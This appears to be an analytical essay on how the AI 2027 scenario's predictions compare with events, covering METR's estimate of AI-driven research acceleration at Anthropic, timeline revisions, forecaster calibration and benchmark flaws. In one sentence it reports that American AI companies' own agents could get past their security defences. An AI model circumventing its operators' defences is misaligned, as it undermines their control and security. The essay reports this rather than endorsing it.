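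*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found that nearly everything the scenario predicted for August 2025 had happened by the end of September, about a month late. A participant in the discussion treated this as a 25% slowdown, which would move the events of January 2027 to June. A fixed one-month delay would move them only to February.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) graded the scenario again in August 2026 and put the pace of progress at 70–90% of the scenario's. Kokotajlo used 75% as his summary figure. At that pace, AI would automate coding in mid-2027, compared with early 2028 at a 60% pace. The rise from 65% to 75% could mean that progress had sped up, but a constant delay of three and a half months would also roughly fit both results, giving 61% at the end of 2025 and 78% in August 2026. With that delay, takeoff would end in spring 2028 instead of December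 2027.

The two gradings do not fully settle this, because the team changed the list of predictions between them, but they do show that a single multiplier leaves out something a planner needs to know. The project could publish the delay in months next to each multiplier, so that readers could see over several gradings which one stayed constant.

### The predictions for the end of 2026

The scenario's chapter on early 2026, "Coding Automation", held up well, but its chapter on mid-2026, "China Wakes Up", did not. The Chinese government had apparently not merged the country's AI projects or made acquiring computing power its overriding priority. The project also thought that leading American companies were less secure than the scenario had predicted, since their own AI agents could get past their defences.

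In the scenario, the leading company has annual revenue of $55 billion and a valuation of $2.5 trillion at the end of 2026. Revenue reached that level early. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared the scenario's $38 billion for September with about $65 billion at Anthropic. Valuations were far behind the scenario in 2025, but by spring 2026 Lifland judged them close to its $1 trillion figure. They would still have had to more than double by December to reach $2.5 trillion.

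The prediction about AI research is the most important one now due, because the rest of the scenario depends on AI speeding up its own development. The scenario predicted that AI would make software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. For most of the year, that figure looked much too high. Then METR spent 11 weeks studying internal data at Anthropic.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. Since October 2025 this number had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the present acceleration to AI. By itself, AI would then have raised the pace of progress to

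1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72

times its former level. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, used a figure of 1.7 and concluded that the acceleration was five months ahead of AI 2027.

The comparison is rougher than "five months" suggests. The scenario's 1.9 applies only to software research. If software accounts for half of AI progress, as the original forecast assumed, the overall speed-up is (1.9 + 1) / 2 = 1.45, so 1.72 would be ahead of the scenario. But Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that METR's estimate of the acceleration runs from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. The estimate drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. AI's contribution to that acceleration would be 1.32, which is behind the scenario.

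Outsiders cannot easily resolve this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepting that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details would help other companies go faster. He may be right, but the public must still rely on METR's judgment about evidence it cannot see.

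The employees' own estimates are not much help. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that staff using the best internal model think they are around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR collected these estimates through informal polls and interviews. In an earlier METR experiment, programmers took longer when they could use AI tools, yet thought the tools had made them faster. The tools have improved a great deal since then, but people may be no better at judging their effect.

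### A surprise for the forecasters

The project had updated its forecasting model less than three months before METR's assessment. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive on the team, the model gave a less than 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had also expected a smaller speed-up, of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Zvi adds that people could argue from public models alone that nothing had changed, but that the unreleased models made the acceleration visible.

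The team's forecasts changed sharply. All of its members now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development. They define this milestone as the point when a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than on the best human researchers working without AI. Before the assessment, Kokotajlo had given only a 50% chance of reaching it before 2029.

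One of their new estimates keeps only the simulations in which AI speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.7 in November 2026. The median arrival date in those simulations is February 2027. But this estimate discards more than 96% of the runs and relies on unusual ones from a model that has just failed a test. When the team also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the date moved later. Their simpler extrapolations range from July 2027 to mid-2028 and seem a safer guide than the February date, partly because some do not rely on METR's estimate. The mid-2028 date comes from extrapolating employees' own reports of how much AI helps them, and one of the late-2027 dates comes from extrapolating Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated its research tasks.

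Kokotajlo's dates had been moving earlier all year. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that his median for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because time horizons kept doubling about every four months. In August his median was November 2027. Forecasters who can predict the direction of their next revision should make it immediately, so repeated revisions in one direction may be a sign of reacting too slowly. Three revisions are too few to be sure, and in 2025 his dates had moved later.

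### Who does the grading

Most of the people who grade AI 2027 also wrote it. They publish their figures, and the averaging method in their first grading made them look worse than the alternatives would have. Still, a grader makes many small decisions. In August the team dropped its old predictions about mid-2025 benchmarks, which included the bad miss on SWE-bench, and about computing power in late 2025, which had gone well. It also wondered whether it should have measured public interest in AI differently, since that was its biggest error. One reader suggested leaving public interest out because it doesn't affect how fast AI improves. That is reasonable, but probably nobody would have suggested it if the prediction had succeeded.

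Kokotajlo got similar dates for automated coding from time horizons, revenue and coding speed, and nearly the same date from the 75% pace. He found this encouraging, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because he chose the inputs for the first three methods himself. The team admitted that it might have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views. It tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, though Lifland had already seen results from a simplified model.

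Other scorecards have similar problems. State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded 69 of its own predictions since 2018 and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Its success rate is 48%, or 57% if partial hits count as half. Neither figure is a good measure of skill, because forecasters can raise their hit rate by making safer predictions. *hurtling through 2026* (2026) has a better design. It lists five tasks that AI had an estimated 80% chance of managing by the end of the year and five harder ones with an estimated 20% chance. If those estimates are well calibrated, AI should manage about four tasks in the first group and one in the second.

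An early check on a forecast depends heavily on which predictions come due first. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". Two years later, the author of a scorecard on the essay rated three of eight predictions as on track: AI's performance at knowledge work, the growth of effective compute, and investment. He rated one as wrong, the claim that open-source models would fade. He left AGI by 2027 and a US government AI project open, and thought it was too early to judge the intelligence explosion or superintelligence. One reader thought open models lagged far enough behind that the prediction about them was not clearly wrong. To limit such disputes, the scorecard's author had stated in advance what evidence would change each verdict.

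### Good forecasts from people who disagree

Epoch AI, with help from the AI Futures Project, reviewed a much broader set of forecasts for 2025. The forecasts came from a survey by the website AI Digest, in which 421 people predicted five benchmark scores and several effects of AI on the world. Most respondents were fairly new to the field, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. The table gives some of their median forecasts.

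| Measure | When they forecast | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, research engineering | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, programming | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, computer security | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
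| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, especially since scores were changing so quickly. OpenAI's o3 model raised the FrontierMath score to 24% around the time of the survey. The forecasters did worse on wider effects such as revenue. Part of the revenue error came from an outdated starting figure, since the three companies were already earning about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. But revenue then grew nearly fivefold, so even someone who started from the correct figure and expected it to triple would have forecast only $19.2 billion.

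Epoch AI also compared people who expected machines to outperform humans by 2030 with people who expected it later. The two groups' forecasts scored similarly, and the second group's small advantage was not statistically significant. We can't use results to decide between rival views that both predict them. Ege Erdil, for example, has argued that AGI is decades away, but he can expect the same benchmark scores as Lifland because he thinks they reveal less about whether AI can do real jobs.

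Suppose a fast view assigns a benchmark result a probability of 0.50 and a slow view assigns it 0.45. If the result occurs, it favours the fast view by a factor of only 1.11. Ten such results, if independent, would favour it by a factor of about 2.9. But benchmark scores are far from independent, since one better model raises most of them, so ten successes may provide little more evidence than one or two.

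In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records on other subjects) about both near-term events and the risk of catastrophe this century. It later scored the questions that had come due by 2025 and found no clear relationship between people's short-run accuracy and how dangerous they thought the future would be. Both groups had underestimated AI. AI won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, but superforecasters had put the chance of this happening by then at 2.3%, and experts at 8.6%.

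People may still learn something about the long run from such misses. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) reports that, within nine months, a later panel had raised its expectations of AI's impact by 2040. But being right about 2025 does not show that a forecaster is right about 2040, particularly if she expects the trend to change in between.

AI 2027 predicts such a change. Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, written in 2021, correctly predicted the popularity of chatbots, American restrictions on exporting AI chips, and training runs costing over $100 million. It also predicted that AI would play the board game Diplomacy as well as human experts in 2025, which Meta's Cicero roughly achieved in 2022. He has since acknowledged that AI propaganda has been less effective than he feared. This is an impressive record for five years, but he considers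 AI 2027 more speculative. The earlier scenario extended fairly ordinary trends, whereas AI 2027 does so for about two years and then predicts that AI research will take off. His earlier success is good evidence that he understands ordinary trends, but much weaker evidence that he is right about the takeoff.

To test the takeoff, forecasters would have to name results that they expect and their rivals don't. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but similarly asked for a more precise one, with intermediate steps that people could check. The best candidate so far is AI's acceleration of research at Anthropic, since people who expect bottlenecks to limit AI's help should expect a small acceleration. But this is also one of the hardest quantities to measure from outside the company.

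### When the measure stops working

Benchmark scores are a proxy for ability, and they can become unreliable before the main claim comes due. In its review, Epoch AI estimated that 5–10% of SWE-bench questions were faulty, so it doubted that faulty questions explained why scores had stalled near 80%. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that it had checked 138 problems that models often failed, and that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16%. A system that solved every problem correctly but failed all the faulty tests would score about 84%, just below the 85% that AI 2027 predicted for mid-2025. OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the problems in training, which can raise scores. Flaws in the benchmark may partly explain the missed prediction that lowered AI 2027's result in the first grading.

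Time horizons become harder to measure as models improve, because METR needs some tasks that the model usually fails. When a model succeeds at nearly every task in METR's collection, the result depends on a few of the longest ones, and METR has to extend its fitted curve beyond them. METR considers horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its present collection. It gave estimates of 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest, a difference of about 4.6 doublings, or a year and a half of progress at four months per doubling.

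This matters for the end-2026 predictions because, in a central run of the AI 2027 model, AI can by then complete tasks of about 120 hours (three working weeks) 80% of the time. Todd used Anthropic's capability index to estimate that the best available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. But his estimate assumes that the index and the length of tasks AI can complete will keep rising together beyond the range where METR can measure both.

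Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that even an accurate horizon would describe the wrong kind of task. He used data that OpenAI and Google published on their internal work. AI succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that take people about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and broken tools. Horizons estimated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

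Some gap is unsurprising, since METR's own staff worked much faster on familiar code than the outsiders it timed. If the ratio stayed at 33, the delay would be only about five doublings, or 20 months at the recent pace. Naam also found that from June to October, OpenAI's real tasks lengthened much more slowly than forecast, which is more worrying for the project. If that continues, the delay will keep growing. But researchers may also give AI harder and vaguer work as it improves, which would hold down the measured success rate even as the models got better. OpenAI could test this by saving a sample of real tasks from one month and giving them to each new model.
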